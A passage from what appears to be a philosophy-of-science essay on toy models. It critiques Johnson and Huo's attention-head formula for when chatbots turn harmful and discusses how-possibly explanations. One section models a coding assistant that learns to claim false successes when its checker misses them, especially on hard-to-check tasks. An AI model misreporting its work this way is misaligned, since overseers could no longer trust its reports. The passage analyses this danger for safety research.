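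The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff has developed the idea further by comparing models with realistic novels. The events of a novel needn't have happened, but the story must be coherent, and its events must follow plausibly from the characters and their circumstances. Readers are good at judging this, and people who study a model supposedly judge it in the same way.

Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, objects that a coherent story can still describe something impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, the police arrest people for crimes that clairvoyants have foreseen. The plot is coherent but requires causes that work backwards in time. An early twentieth-century novel featured a machine that disturbed the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Readers of the time had no reason to find the machine implausible, and the novel would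 have misled them about what is possible.

A defender of credibility could reply that models are credible in a stricter sense than novels. But then our experience of reading novels is no longer evidence that we can recognize this kind of credibility. The defender could instead say that credibility is good evidence when the person judging has the right background knowledge. Sugden leans toward this second reply. In a passage quoted in the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling*, he requires a model's assumptions to fit what is known about causes in the real world.

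Sjölin Wirling thinks this still has to be worked out, including which knowledge is needed and where it comes from. It can't come from a theory of the target, because models like Schelling's don't have one. Knowledge of the laws of nature would not help much either, because nobody doubted that segregation without racist preferences is compatible with the laws of physics. The question was whether it is possible given how people and cities work, and the social sciences have few laws that could settle that.

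The sense of "possible" matters because a possibility result only refutes an impossibility claim of the same kind. Showing that faster-than-light travel involves no contradiction doesn't refute a physicist who says the laws of nature forbid it. Similarly, a proof that some neural network could behave badly doesn't refute a developer who says a particular network can't, given its design and training.

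The objection is serious for toy models of neural networks, because a physicist's sense of what is credible comes largely from studying magnets and gases and may not work for chatbots.

*Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* (Sjölin Wirling, 2022) builds on work by the philosopher Sònia Roca-Royes to offer a different basis for such judgements. If other horses of the same breed and size have jumped a 1.3-metre fence, we have good reason to think that a young stallion could too. But the similarities have to be relevant to the question. If one of those horses is a mare that has given birth, that is no reason to think the stallion could give birth. Sjölin Wirling suggests that scientists build models when they can't find a real case that is similar enough, and that a model is evidence of what is possible for its target when the two are similar in the relevant respects.

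On this account, some toy neural networks have an advantage over Schelling's agents. A small trained network is a real network rather than a representation of one, so whatever it does is possible for at least one network. If it learns to cheat on a test, it is a counterexample to the claim that networks trained this way never cheat. A formula worked out on paper lacks this advantage. Even with a trained network, whether the result applies to a particular chatbot depends on whether the two are similar in the relevant respects. Sharing a training rule may be enough if the behaviour depends only on that rule, but not if it also depends on size or data.

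### What it takes to explain what actually happened

Reutlinger and colleagues set a higher standard for actual understanding. A scientist has it only by grasping an explanation whose assumptions are at least approximately true. Toy models contain deliberate falsehoods, so their users have to justify these in some way that leaves the explanation true. Reutlinger and colleagues consider three ways to do it:

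- Put back what the model left out and check that the answer changes little. This takes a theory that says how to do it, which Schelling's model lacks.
- Show that the false assumptions concern only things that make no difference. This is the strategy behind minimal models, and nobody has carried it out for the checkerboard.
- Read the model as describing a tendency, which operates fully only when nothing interferes. A falling leaf has the same tendency to accelerate as a stone, and physicists can calculate how air resistance modifies it. Nobody knows how a tendency that comes from mild preferences combines with discrimination by landlords.

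They conclude that an embedded toy model can provide actual understanding if its theory justifies the idealizations in one of these ways. None of the three clearly works for Schelling's model, but they don't claim this of every autonomous model.

Adding detail can make a toy model more realistic, but it can also make the model harder to grasp, and being easy to grasp was its main attraction. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm, by the sociologist Peter Hedström, with 87,924 agents whose ages, marital status and backgrounds come from real records. It is much more realistic than the checkerboard model, but hardly anyone could grasp how it works as a whole.

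Nguyen's *It's not a game* defends toy models as accurate, which seems to support the opposite view. Properly interpreted, Schelling's checkerboard model might mean that mild preferences make a city prone to segregation. This is probably true of Chicago, even though the city is not a checkerboard.

The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. Verreault-Julien notes that in ◇(p because q), the merely possible part can be p, q or the "because". Suppose a forest is so dry that a dropped cigarette would set it alight, but lightning starts the fire that burns it down. A model of how cigarettes start fires would represent this forest accurately, because the forest was prone to such fires and did burn, even though a cigarette wasn't the cause. Similarly, Schelling's model may be right about the preferences of a real city's residents, about the ability of those preferences to produce segregation,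 and about the city being segregated, without identifying why it is segregated.

Even if a researcher shows that a mechanism exists in a chatbot, that the mechanism can cause harmful answers, and that the chatbot gives harmful answers, it doesn't follow that the mechanism caused them. This is easy to overlook when a toy model seems to fit the chatbot well.

### Ignorance and the number of possibilities

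An explanation is possible in the epistemic sense if our knowledge doesn't rule it out, so the less we know, the more how-possibly explanations we have. Verreault-Julien illustrates this with the unusual blood clots that some people developed in early 2021 after receiving AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. A haematologist listed several possible causes: the modified virus that carries the vaccine's genetic material (the vector), an additive, or something in the production process. A person with no medical training could have ruled out fewer explanations, but nobody would have preferred their longer list to the haematologist's.

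The problem is worse when the explanation comes from a system nobody fully understands, such as a large neural network. Verreault-Julien offers three replies for such cases, each with an example.

One reply is that we may know enough about how the system works. Biologists wanted to know which colours best hide an animal, partly to explain why tigers are orange rather than green. Testing all 16,777,216 colours that a screen can show was impractical, so they timed how quickly people spotted objects of some colours and trained a network to predict the rest. The possible explanation is that orange looks green to a tiger's prey, so tigers were under little pressure to turn green. The biologists then tested 25 of the network's predictions on people, and the results matched. This gave them some reason to think the network had picked up real differences in visibility.

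Another reply is that we may know whether something is possible in one sense but not in another. Mathematicians have proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if it has enough neurons. So it is mathematically possible for a network to approximate whatever the visual part of the brain computes. The theorem doesn't establish whether a network could learn to do so, or whether the brain does it in a similar way.

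The last reply is that an explanation may be worth pursuing before there is much evidence for it. For example, researchers used AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, to suggest why the Omicron variant of the coronavirus was so infectious. Their explanation was worth investigating even though they couldn't say how AlphaFold reached its predictions and stated that laboratory methods would have to confirm the result.

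These replies don't all support the same decisions. If an explanation is worth pursuing, that is a good reason to fund an experiment, but not to release or withdraw a product. A toy model also differs from AlphaFold in that its maker usually understands it completely. The maker doesn't know whether the target works the same way, and understanding the model better doesn't help answer that.

The puzzle doesn't arise for objective possibility, because not knowing about something doesn't make it objectively possible. A toy model meant to show what can really happen should therefore meet the objective standard.

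### Danger is easier to show than safety

To see what a possibility result can do in a safety argument, suppose a company trains an assistant to fix software bugs. The company says the assistant can't learn to hide its failures, because nothing in its training text shows anyone hiding a failure.

A critic answers with a toy model. After a failure, the assistant either reports it, which earns 0.4 points, or claims success. A false claim earns 1 point, or nothing if a checker catches it. If the checker catches a fraction c of false claims, a false claim earns 1 − c points on average. The assistant tries both options at random at first, and training strengthens whichever earns more. It therefore learns to make false claims whenever c is below 0.6.

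This result defeats the company's argument that hiding failures requires examples of it, because in the model the reward is enough. The critic still needs two things to be true of the real assistant, as they are of the model: its training rewards apparent success, and its checker can be fooled. The company can find out whether both are true.

But the critic can't say how likely the problem is without measuring c for the checkers companies use. The model contains no information about which checkers those are, so the fact that false claims win for 60 per cent of the values c could take doesn't mean there is a 60 per cent chance of trouble.

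Now suppose the company does measure how often the checker catches false claims, and the rate is 70 per cent. A false claim then earns 0.3 points on average, less than an honest report earns. The company publishes the calculation and concludes that its assistant will not hide failures.

This argument fails, although it uses the same model and a real measurement. Suppose two-thirds of the tasks are easy to check and one-third are hard to check, and the checker catches 95 per cent of false claims on the easy tasks but only 20 per cent on the hard ones. The average catch rate is still 70 per cent. On easy tasks a false claim earns 0.05 points, but on hard tasks it earns 0.8, twice as much as an honest report. An assistant that can tell the two kinds of task apart will learn to be honest when the task is easy to check and to hide its failures when it isn't.

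The company could add hard and easy tasks to its model. But the assistant might also learn to make failed tasks harder to check, or a software update might make the checker worse. The company has to block every way the harm could happen, while the critic had to find only one.

The asymmetry comes from logic, not from one side being more careful. A sound model in which harm occurs shows that harm is possible, which contradicts "this cannot happen". A model in which no harm occurs shows only that harm can be absent. That is rarely in dispute, and it is compatible with harm in nearly every real system. To support "this will not happen", someone has to show that the model's assumptions hold in the real system or that departures from them don't matter. Showing that the model and the system belong to the same universality class would establish the second for some behaviours, but a toy model alone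 doesn't establish either.

The critic's side must also meet a condition: the result must not depend on an assumption that is false of the target. The frictionless puck described earlier slides for ever, but this doesn't show that a real puck could. Similarly, suppose another company gives its assistant only tasks with automatic tests that catch every false claim. Then c is 1, a false claim earns nothing, and the critic's model gives no reason to think this assistant can learn to hide failures.

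A model's conclusion can hold even if some of its assumptions are false. No real company gives exactly 0.4 points for an honest report, but if the true figure is 0.5, false claims still score higher whenever c is below 0.5. Correcting a false assumption shows whether the conclusion depends on it. This can be useful even when the conclusion no longer holds. The second company has learned that its safety depends on its tests being complete, so it knows to check whether they are complete for any other work it gives the assistant.

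A sound how-possibly explanation removes one common reason for doing nothing about a danger, the belief that the harm couldn't happen. The right response still depends on how bad the harm would be and what it would take to prevent it.

### From possible to actual

Suppose users discover that the first company's assistant does hide some of its failures. The critic's model gives one possible explanation, but there are others. If the company was wrong about the training text, the assistant may have learned the habit from people who exaggerate their successes online. Or it may not notice that it has failed.

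The company can first check the parts of the mechanism separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain, using its training records to see how often the checker missed false claims. If the checker caught nearly all of them, even on hard tasks, the critic's explanation is doubtful. If it missed most of them, the explanation becomes more likely, though other explanations remain possible. The equivalent check for Schelling's model is to ask residents what mix of neighbours they would accept.

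The company can get stronger evidence by retraining the assistant with a better checker and changing nothing else. If this intervention makes false claims rare, they depended on the checker, and many philosophers regard this kind of dependence as the mark of an actual explanation. Schelling's model probably fails this test for many real cities, which might well have become segregated even if nobody had the mild preference it describes.

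Interventions can mislead when two causes are each sufficient. If mild preferences and discrimination would each have segregated a city, removing only one leaves it segregated, and an observer might wrongly conclude that neither matters. An experimenter has to remove each cause separately and then both together. A developer can do this with a neural network in several training runs, though nobody can do it with Chicago.

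It also helps to look for evidence that can distinguish between the rival explanations. Verreault-Julien recalls an image classifier that accurately told wolves from huskies in its test pictures by detecting the snow behind the wolves, although the natural explanation was that it recognized the wolves themselves. Another thousand pictures of wolves in snow would have fit both explanations, but a single picture of a wolf on grass could have shown which was right.

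For the same reason, a closer fit to existing data is rather weak evidence. Reutlinger and colleagues report that the gas model of incomes described earlier matches real incomes better if its people save part of their money instead of pooling all of it. This change makes the model more realistic and may well improve it, but the better fit doesn't rule out other mechanisms that could produce the same distribution.

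The investigation of the blood clots used several of these methods. Researchers at first thought the vaccine was unlikely to be responsible, but further data supported the hypothesis that it was. The next question was which part of the vaccine was responsible. Models and laboratory experiments suggested it was the vector, which counted against the additives and the production process. The haematologist had listed this explanation from the start, but there was now more evidence against the others.

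## A physics formula for when chatbots turn harmful

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo present their one-head model as more than a how-possibly explanation. In a series of papers from April 2025 to July 2026, they argue that a chatbot can turn from good output to bad without any randomness, that a formula can forecast the turn, and that such failures are therefore a foreseeable engineering risk in law. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the evidence for the forecast is much weaker than the number of tests suggests. The legal claim is probably right, though the formula adds little support for it.

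### How an attention head works

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention head compares vectors by their dot products. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 4), for example, is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. It is larger when the vectors are longer and when they point in more similar directions. To help produce the next token, a head goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix of learned numbers to get a "query", and every token's vector by another matrix to get a "key".
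2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives every token a score.
3. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Scores of 0 and 1, for instance, become weights of 0.27 and 0.73.
4. It multiplies each token's vector by a third matrix and by the token's weight, and adds up the results. The sum is the context vector, c.

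Johnson and Huo's model has one head with nothing after it, unlike a real model, where many heads pass their results on to further layers. The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with c.

### Deriving the formula

Let G be the vector of a good token and B the vector of a bad one. Johnson and Huo choose matrices that leave every vector unchanged, so the head compares the tokens' own vectors. Suppose the prompt consists of tokens P₁, P₂ and so on, none of them equal to G, and the head has since produced n copies of G. The last token is then G, so G is the query. Each prompt token gets a weight proportional to e^(Pᵢ·G), and each copy of G gets one proportional to e^(G·G). The context vector is therefore proportional to

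Σ e^(Pᵢ·G) Pᵢ + n e^(G·G) G.

The output turns bad when c·B overtakes c·G. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n* = [Σ e^(Pᵢ·G) Pᵢ·(G − B)] / [e^(G·G) G·(B − G)].

The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favours good output over bad, and the denominator measures how strongly each new good token favours bad output over good. The formula then subtracts the number of copies of G already in the prompt from the result.

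Good tokens can favour a bad one when G·B is larger than G·G, because a context vector c pointing along G then has a larger dot product with B than with G itself. At first the prompt keeps c away from that direction. As good tokens accumulate, the prompt's share of the weights shrinks, and eventually B has the larger dot product with c.

Take G = (1, 0), B = (1.1, −0.5) and a prompt of three identical tokens with the vector (0, 1). Suppose also that the head may produce only G or B, since otherwise it would just repeat the prompt token. Each prompt token contributes e⁰ × 0.5 = 0.5 to the top, which comes to 1.5. The bottom is e × 0.1, or 0.272. The ratio is about 5.5, so the output should turn after six good tokens. The scores confirm this:

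| Good tokens so far | c·G | c·B | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.261 | good |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.670 | good |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.811 | good |
| 6 | 0.845 | 0.851 | bad |

The timing of the turn is very sensitive to the vectors, so a user would have to know them very accurately to predict it usefully. If the first entry of B is 1.05 instead of 1.1, the ratio doubles to about 11 and the head produces 12 good tokens before the turn. At 1.01, it produces 56 good tokens. At 1 or below, the output never turns.

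The delayed turn also requires B to be longer than G. If the two vectors have the same length, G·B cannot exceed G·G, so the head either produces bad output from the start or never does.

In April 2025, Johnson and Huo used the formula to ask whether users should be polite to a chatbot. They argued that words such as "please" have a negligible effect on the timing because their vectors are at right angles to those of the substantive good and bad tokens. This is correct if the vectors do lie at right angles. But in August, in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, Johnson and Huo (2025) gave politeness as an example of content that doesn't lie at right angles and that produces an additional turn. The formula can't show which assumption is right, so somebody has to measure the vectors.

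### What the formula leaves out

For this one-head model the formula is exact. Johnson and Huo point out that it will always match a numerical simulation of the head, but this only confirms their algebra. A real language model contains much more:

- Other heads and layers. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads in 12 layers.
- Learned query and key matrices. These allow a head to look for particular relations between tokens, whereas the simplified head can only measure how well two vectors align.
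- Feed-forward blocks. These are layers of ordinary neurons that transform each token's vector after the attention heads have acted.
- Skip connections and normalization. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and normalization rescales vectors to a standard length.
- Word order. Shuffling the words of the prompt does not change the formula's answer.
- Random sampling. Chatbots usually pick among the likely next tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely ones. The simplified head always takes the token with the highest score.

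Whether these omissions matter depends on the claim. A modeller can leave out nearly anything and still show that attention can cause a chatbot to turn harmful, but predicting when a particular chatbot will do so requires showing that the missing parts don't change the timing.

### Can a model turn without randomness?

The worked example is already a sound how-possibly explanation, because it shows that attention alone can produce a run of good output followed by bad, without any randomness. Johnson and Huo also show similar turns in GPT-2 when it always picks its highest-scoring token. Huo and Johnson then removed GPT-2's feed-forward blocks and normalization, and the remaining network still began to repeat itself. These results come from real networks, so they refute the view that only random sampling causes such turns.

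GPT-2 had no safety training, though, and getting stuck on a phrase is different from giving dangerous advice. The August 2025 paper lists, as examples of tipping, invented precedents in a court filing and Air Canada chatbots that offered refunds for bereavement travel. Nobody has reported the internal vectors behind these answers. The formula describes one way the answers could have arisen, but a chatbot might equally have imitated false statements in its training text or lacked the relevant fact from the start.

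### Adding layers

In July 2026, Huo and Johnson derived a version with any number of layers. It is easiest to follow through the prompt's share, p. If a prompt token P is followed by copies of G, each position ends up with a mixture of P and G in the proportions p and 1 − p. The output turns when p falls below

p* = G·(B − G) / [(P − G)·(G − B)].

One example in the August 2025 paper has P = (0.383, −0.321), G = (0.820, 0) and B = (0.866, 0.5). The critical share is then 21 per cent, and a single head reaches it after three good tokens.

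With more layers, the timing of the turn depends on how they spread their attention. Suppose each layer weighs all the tokens so far equally and a skip connection adds the result to the layer's input. The turn then comes after two good tokens with one layer, five with two layers, and ten with three. Huo and Johnson show that in this limit extra layers delay the turn without bound. In the opposite limit, where each position gives nearly all its weight to a single token, deeper layers change little, and about five layers are enough to determine the timing in a stack of up to 20.

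The feed-forward blocks, which the one-head model omits, help determine which limit applies. In the complete GPT-2, attention concentrated on a few tokens in the deeper layers, except the last. When Huo and Johnson removed the feed-forward blocks but kept the normalization, attention stayed spread out. Output can still turn from good to harmful despite these differences, but the one-head model's formula no longer gives the number of good tokens before the turn.

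### Six tests

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, reported six tests in May 2026. In this version of the formula, the vectors come from the late layers of a trained model, usually the second-to-last, and not from the tokens themselves. G and B are averages over six sample phrases each, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat", and c is an average over the conversation so far. The quantity

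x = c·(B − G)

is negative when the good answer is ahead and positive when the bad one is.

| Test | What Johnson and Huo did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth through the layers | Tracked x through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters | x grew 327 to 405 times on three contested prompts and 25 times on a factual one |
| Timing class | Predicted an immediate or a delayed turn for three prompts on seven models | 19 of 21 correct |
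| Full architecture | Ran one complete layer with 50 sets of random weights | A bad token within 12 steps every time, and at step 5 in 40 runs |
| Temperature | Raised the sampling temperature of Pythia-12B and of Llama-3.1-70B, a larger open model | Output moved between repetition, switching and noise |
| Commercial chatbots | Compared the formula with two published studies of harmful answers | Four features of one study resembled terms in the formula |
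| Long conversations | Analysed 207,443 chatbot turns from 19 people | The earlier share of bad turns predicted the next one, but length did not |

The timing test is the most direct, but its 90 per cent success rate comes from 21 cases that cover only three questions, each put to seven models. The questions were whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous, and whether it is fun to hurt people. The models probably learned from similar text, so they are likely to get the same question right or wrong together. Johnson and Huo compare their score with coin-tossing, which would do at least as well about once in 9,000 tries. Coin-tossing is too weak a comparison because most of the turns were immediate. In the February test described earlier, which used the same questions on six of the seven models, always predicting an immediate turn was right in 13 of 18 cases, only three fewer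 than the formula. Guesses with that 72 per cent chance of being right would do at least as well as the formula on those 18 cases about once in 11 tries.

A more serious problem is that Johnson and Huo use the same calculation to predict an immediate turn and to observe one. They let the model produce one token, compute the vector of the lengthened text, and predict an immediate turn if that vector's dot product with B is at least as large as its dot product with G. According to the methods section of their February paper, they date the observed turn to the first step at which this same inequality holds. On these definitions, the 13 immediate cases had to come out right, so only the other five tested the formula, which got three of them right.

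Johnson and Huo also ran a check that avoids this problem. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, classified 704 sentences from the six smaller models as good or bad, and human readers agreed with every label. The labels matched the vector calculation in 16 of 18 cases. Both mismatches were false alarms on sentences such as "The Earth is not flat", whose vectors lie close to those of "The Earth is flat". These appear to be the only two outputs without a bad sentence. If so, a monitor that always raised the alarm would also have scored 16. The labels also counted off-topic or garbled sentences as bad, and small models produce many of those.

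None of these scores measures how well the formula predicts the number of good outputs before a delayed turn to bad ones. That prediction distinguishes the formula from a simple warning that an answer will be bad.

The full-architecture test is meant to show that the components missing from the simple head hardly matter. The simple head turned at step 4, and the complete layer turned at step 5.1 on average. But the layer's weights were only partly random. Johnson and Huo started from matrices that reproduce the simple head, added about 5 per cent noise, and included a feed-forward block with small random weights. The test therefore shows that the turn survives small disturbances, but training can produce matrices very different from the simple head's. Individual components also mattered. Adding only a skip connection made the turn happen earlier, at step 2, and normalization happened to cancel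 this effect.

The test of growth through the layers measured x inside a model and did not measure the timing of any output. The figure of 405 is large partly because x starts close to zero. x also rises if the vectors get longer from layer to layer, even if their directions stay the same. Huo and Johnson's July paper treats this lengthening as a separate contribution. The contrast with the factual question about the capital of France is more informative, but it relies on one control prompt.

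The temperature test concerned repetition. Johnson and Huo grouped sentences by their spelling and classified the output as frozen, switching, complex or noisy. As the temperature rose, Llama-3.1-70B went from switching to complex to frozen, then back and forth before settling into noise. Johnson and Huo consider this consistent with a noisy nonlinear equation for x. This sequence provides little support for such an equation because so many others would also be consistent with it.

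### Chatbots and their users

The remaining tests used data from commercial chatbots, whose internal vectors Johnson and Huo could not examine. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had sent high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o and judged 53 per cent of 1,200 answers harmful. Johnson and Huo matched four features of these results to parts of the formula. For example, the share of harmful answers differed by topic (44 per cent for self-harm and 66 per cent for eating disorders). They matched this to the fact that the formula gives different results for different vectors, but almost any theory would allow for differences between topics.

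They also computed the sign of x on Pythia-12B for eight prompts from the group's case studies, and it was right in all eight cases. But Pythia-12B is a different model from ChatGPT, and the prompts came from case studies of harm, so someone who always predicted harm would presumably have been right every time too.

A second study by the same group is evidence that details matter. The group held the same kind of escalating conversation, about planning violence, with ten chatbots. The share of harmful responses ranged from 31 per cent for Claude to 100 per cent for Perplexity. All ten use attention, so the difference must come from something else, such as training, filters or the instructions that companies give their products. Johnson and Huo accept that such safeguards can work, but argue that training changes the vectors without removing the competition between them. They may well be right,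 but a person choosing between chatbots needs to know how much their rates of harmful responses differ.

The largest dataset came from a Stanford study of people who reported psychological harm after talking to chatbots. Johnson and Huo used the study's message labels to predict whether the chatbot's next turn would be bad. They report odds ratios (1 means no effect) of 4.7 for the share of earlier turns that were bad, 2.7 for a bad user message just before, and 1.04 for the length of the conversation, which is indistinguishable from no effect. They argue that only an account like theirs predicts this order.

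A much simpler account also predicts this result. Suppose half of all conversations are about ordinary topics, where 10 per cent of turns are bad, and half are about a user's delusion, where 50 per cent are bad. Suppose also that no turn influences any other. A long history still shows which kind of conversation it is, and the odds of a bad turn are nine times as high in conversations about a delusion. A single previous turn is a less reliable clue, with an odds ratio of 2.4, and conversation length has an odds ratio of exactly 1. Johnson and Huo found the same order, which this account produces without any competition for attention.

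The simple account can't explain one result. Within a conversation, bad turns were bunched more tightly than they would be in a random order. But this would also happen if a topic lasted for several turns and then changed. The regression used only the labels, so it can't distinguish a cause inside the model from one in the subject of the conversation. All 207,443 turns come from 19 people, nearly 11,000 each on average, who were in the study because they reported harm.

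### Did the 2025 paper predict this?

Johnson and Huo present the Stanford result as confirming predictions they published in April 2025, 11 months before the data appeared. This would be valuable if correct, because nobody can fit a prediction to data that don't exist yet. The three predictions are that the share of earlier content that is bad matters more than length, that a bad message from the user is a strong trigger, and that bad output tends to persist.

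The main text of the April 2025 paper clearly contains only the last of these, that once the output turns bad, it stays bad. Otherwise it deals with a single response to a single prompt, with no further messages from the user, and it doesn't compare the content of a history with its length.

The formula does imply something like the other predictions. If the prompt in the worked example also contains one bad token, the turn comes after two good tokens instead of six, and with two bad tokens it comes immediately. But the formula doesn't imply that length is irrelevant, since adding three more copies of the neutral token delays the turn from six good tokens to 12.

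The most distinctive idea in the April paper is that a long run of good output can itself cause bad output. The Stanford regression didn't test this, but it found that a bad turn was less likely to come next in conversations with fewer bad turns so far, and that conversation length made no difference. These findings don't support the idea, but they don't refute it either, since a switch from good to bad output might be rare or depend on the topic.

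### Where the shift arises

The explanation of what causes a turn also changed across the papers. In April 2025, Johnson and Huo wrote that a turn depends on the prompt and on the training that "provides the token embeddings", the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They described its timing as "hard-wired" from the start. By February 2026 they had found that vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions. The May 2026 paper rejects the earlier explanation outright. In Pythia-12B, x was close to zero at the input and briefly favoured the good answer. It moved towards the bad one only in later layers.

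Johnson and Huo deserve credit for reporting this discovery about the model, but it undermines the claim that the other layers can be left out. The formula now starts from vectors that nearly all the layers have already shaped, so replacing those layers with different ones would change the vectors and the prediction.

Measuring a model's inputs instead of deriving them is acceptable, and physicists do it with critical temperatures. But physicists have also shown why the exponents they combine with those measurements hold for any fluid. A similar justification for the tipping formula would show that the competition in the last layer follows the one-head equation, whatever the earlier layers do. So far, the tests have established this only for small disturbances of the simple head.

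### The defence of simplicity

Johnson and Huo give several reasons for leaving out so much. The most interesting is an argument from universality, which they made in August 2025. They reason that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini differ in many ways but all occasionally turn from good output to bad, so a science of tipping "does not have to account for all the multilayer architecture details".

The argument would be stronger if the shared behaviour were more specific. Fluids and magnets share measured values of critical exponents, which few theories could reproduce by accident. All chatbots, and most people, sometimes give a good answer and then a bad one, so many theories could account for that pattern. Chatbots also all learn to predict the next token from much the same text, so attention may not be the cause of the behaviour they share.

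They also compare the head to an atom. Many properties of a solid, such as its transparency, come from its atoms, so the properties of a network may come from its heads. If a single head can tip, they wrote in April 2025, connections between heads may amplify the effect by tipping other heads too. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, therefore look for a minimal mechanism in a single effective head. But connections can also cancel an effect. Bhattacharjee and Lee, whose test appears below, switched off heads in GPT-2 and found that some worked against others.

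In May 2026, Johnson and Huo added that one could put the missing details back, but that the extra complexity "would amount to rebuilding the AI itself". They consider simplicity the point of the model. This is a good defence of a model that people use to think with or to choose experiments. It doesn't help someone who needs the number of safe answers, because that number changed whenever Johnson and Huo put a detail back.

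### An outside test and a later result

Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, independently examined the physics behind the formula. They gave GPT-2 twenty prompts, such as "The opposite of hot is", each with a right and a wrong continuation. For each of the model's 144 attention heads, they calculated how much that head alone favoured the right word and compared this with the whole model's preference.

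Of the 144 heads, they picked the one with the strongest correlation, −0.70, which they call strong evidence for the theory. The minus sign means that the head tended to push against the model's final choice. With only 20 prompts, at least one of the 144 heads would show a correlation this strong by chance about one time in ten, if the heads were independent. On the one prompt where they switched the head off, the gap between the right and wrong words barely changed, from −0.85 to −0.88. Switching off a comparison head changed it to −1.72. They conclude that the output comes from many heads acting together, which is hard to reconcile with a one-head model. They did not test the timing of a turn.

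The same group later ran a better experiment. In *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, Johnson, Huo and Li (2026) looked for a direction inside Llama-3.1-70B that separates repetitive text from varied text. They found it using one set of runs and tested it on 140 others. A run's average position along the direction had a correlation of 0.93 with how repetitive its text was. Pushing the model's internal state along the direction increased repetition, so the direction has a causal effect. Interventions like this can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one.

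However, it explains repetition under one fixed prompt, not harm. The results also give limited support to the theory's equations. These give a curved relation between the state at one step and the next, but a straight line predicted the test runs about as well. Temperature, another omitted detail, affected the behaviour more than the earlier papers suggested. In August 2025, Johnson and Huo wrote that a higher temperature "simply broadens this transition". A year later, Johnson and colleagues found that raising it moved most of the output of 11 models from repetitive patterns to complex or noisy ones, with the halfway point at temperatures between 0.43 and 0.56.

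### What a forecast would require

The formula would also be hard to use as a warning signal because, with six sample phrases for each kind of answer, the sign of x is often uncertain. In the February paper, the 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero for many combinations of model and prompt. Johnson and Huo rely on agreement between models to show that the sign is right overall, but a monitor has to judge one conversation at a time. It would also have to handle negation, and many more safe conversations than dangerous ones.

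The formula may also be detecting something that simpler methods can find. Earlier research had identified a direction in chat models' internal states that is linked to refusing requests. On the harm-related prompts, the line from G to B partly overlapped with a direction of this kind (a cosine of 0.38 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction). A basic classifier trained on the same layer might therefore give as good a warning without any theory of tipping.

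A convincing test would use many new prompts, including many where the output turns bad only after some good sentences. Johnson and Huo would publish the predicted number of good sentences for each prompt before anyone generated the text, as Sornette's group sealed its forecasts of market crashes. Human readers would then find the first bad sentence without seeing any vectors. The formula would have to beat both a classifier and a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. Unlike a climate scientist, a developer can run such a test thousands of times in an afternoon.

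### A foreseeable engineering risk?

Restrepo and colleagues base their legal argument on the fact that a chatbot's turn to harmful output is deterministic. They reason that if fabrication follows from a chatbot's design and input, a lawyer can't call it an unimaginable accident. Huo and Johnson's July paper extends this to a "broad class of AI failures".

Whether a process is deterministic has little to do with whether people can foresee its results. A casino can't predict a roll of the dice, but it can foresee that some players will win. A machine may also follow fixed rules and still produce results that nobody can calculate in advance. Invented precedents are foreseeable because chatbots have repeatedly produced them. In 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing such cases, and the American Bar Association issued guidance on generative AI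 the following year. A lawyer who has heard of either can foresee the risk without understanding how attention heads work.

The legal paper's worked example also fails to support one of the paper's main points. Restrepo and colleagues assign vectors to four kinds of content: neutral facts (0.4, −0.3), sound reasoning (0.8, 0), a difficult legal question (−0.2, −0.2) and an invented precedent (0.9, 0.5). The prompt consists of two facts and two instances of the difficult question. With these numbers, the head restates the facts twice, then produces six pieces of sound reasoning, followed by the invented precedent. Restrepo and colleagues call the difficult question "the primary destabilizing element" and conclude that the tool is most likely to fail when a lawyer most needs help.

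In the legal paper's own model, the difficult question has the opposite effect. Its vector favours sound reasoning over invention, so it delays the turn. Without the question, the head produces only two pieces of sound reasoning before it invents a case. The February 2026 paper, which shares two authors with the legal paper, uses the same four vectors to show that this kind of content delays the turn. Chatbots may be less reliable on unsettled points of law, where they have had less to learn from, but this model is not evidence of that.

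A claim against a company that sells a chatbot would be harder to make than one against a lawyer. Restrepo and colleagues cite a New York case, *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which the court allowed claims about the design of an algorithm to proceed, and they suggest that similar claims against AI vendors may become viable. Such a claim would probably depend on what the company knew about its product and what it could have done differently. Records of internal tests and user complaints would be directly relevant, whereas the formula is not supported by measurements from any commercial chatbot. One of the legal paper's authors works for d-AI-ta Consulting, a firm Johnson co-founded that advises on the use of AI.

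Restrepo and colleagues recommend verifying every citation, quotation and holding in a document that a chatbot helped to write, because a lawyer who finds the first few citations correct may stop checking just before the invented one. This advice is sensible whether a false citation comes from a tipping point, a gap in the training data or a random choice of token.

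## Singular learning theory as a basis for safety claims

The tipping formula is exact for one attention head, and Johnson and Huo had to argue that it applied to anything larger. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, is a set of theorems about how statistical models learn from data. It starts from a stronger position because the theorems cover large neural networks as well as tiny ones, but they describe an idealized form of learning, mostly in the limit of unlimited data. Some safety researchers hope to use them to explain why training might produce a different system from the one its developers intended.

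### How much room a solution has

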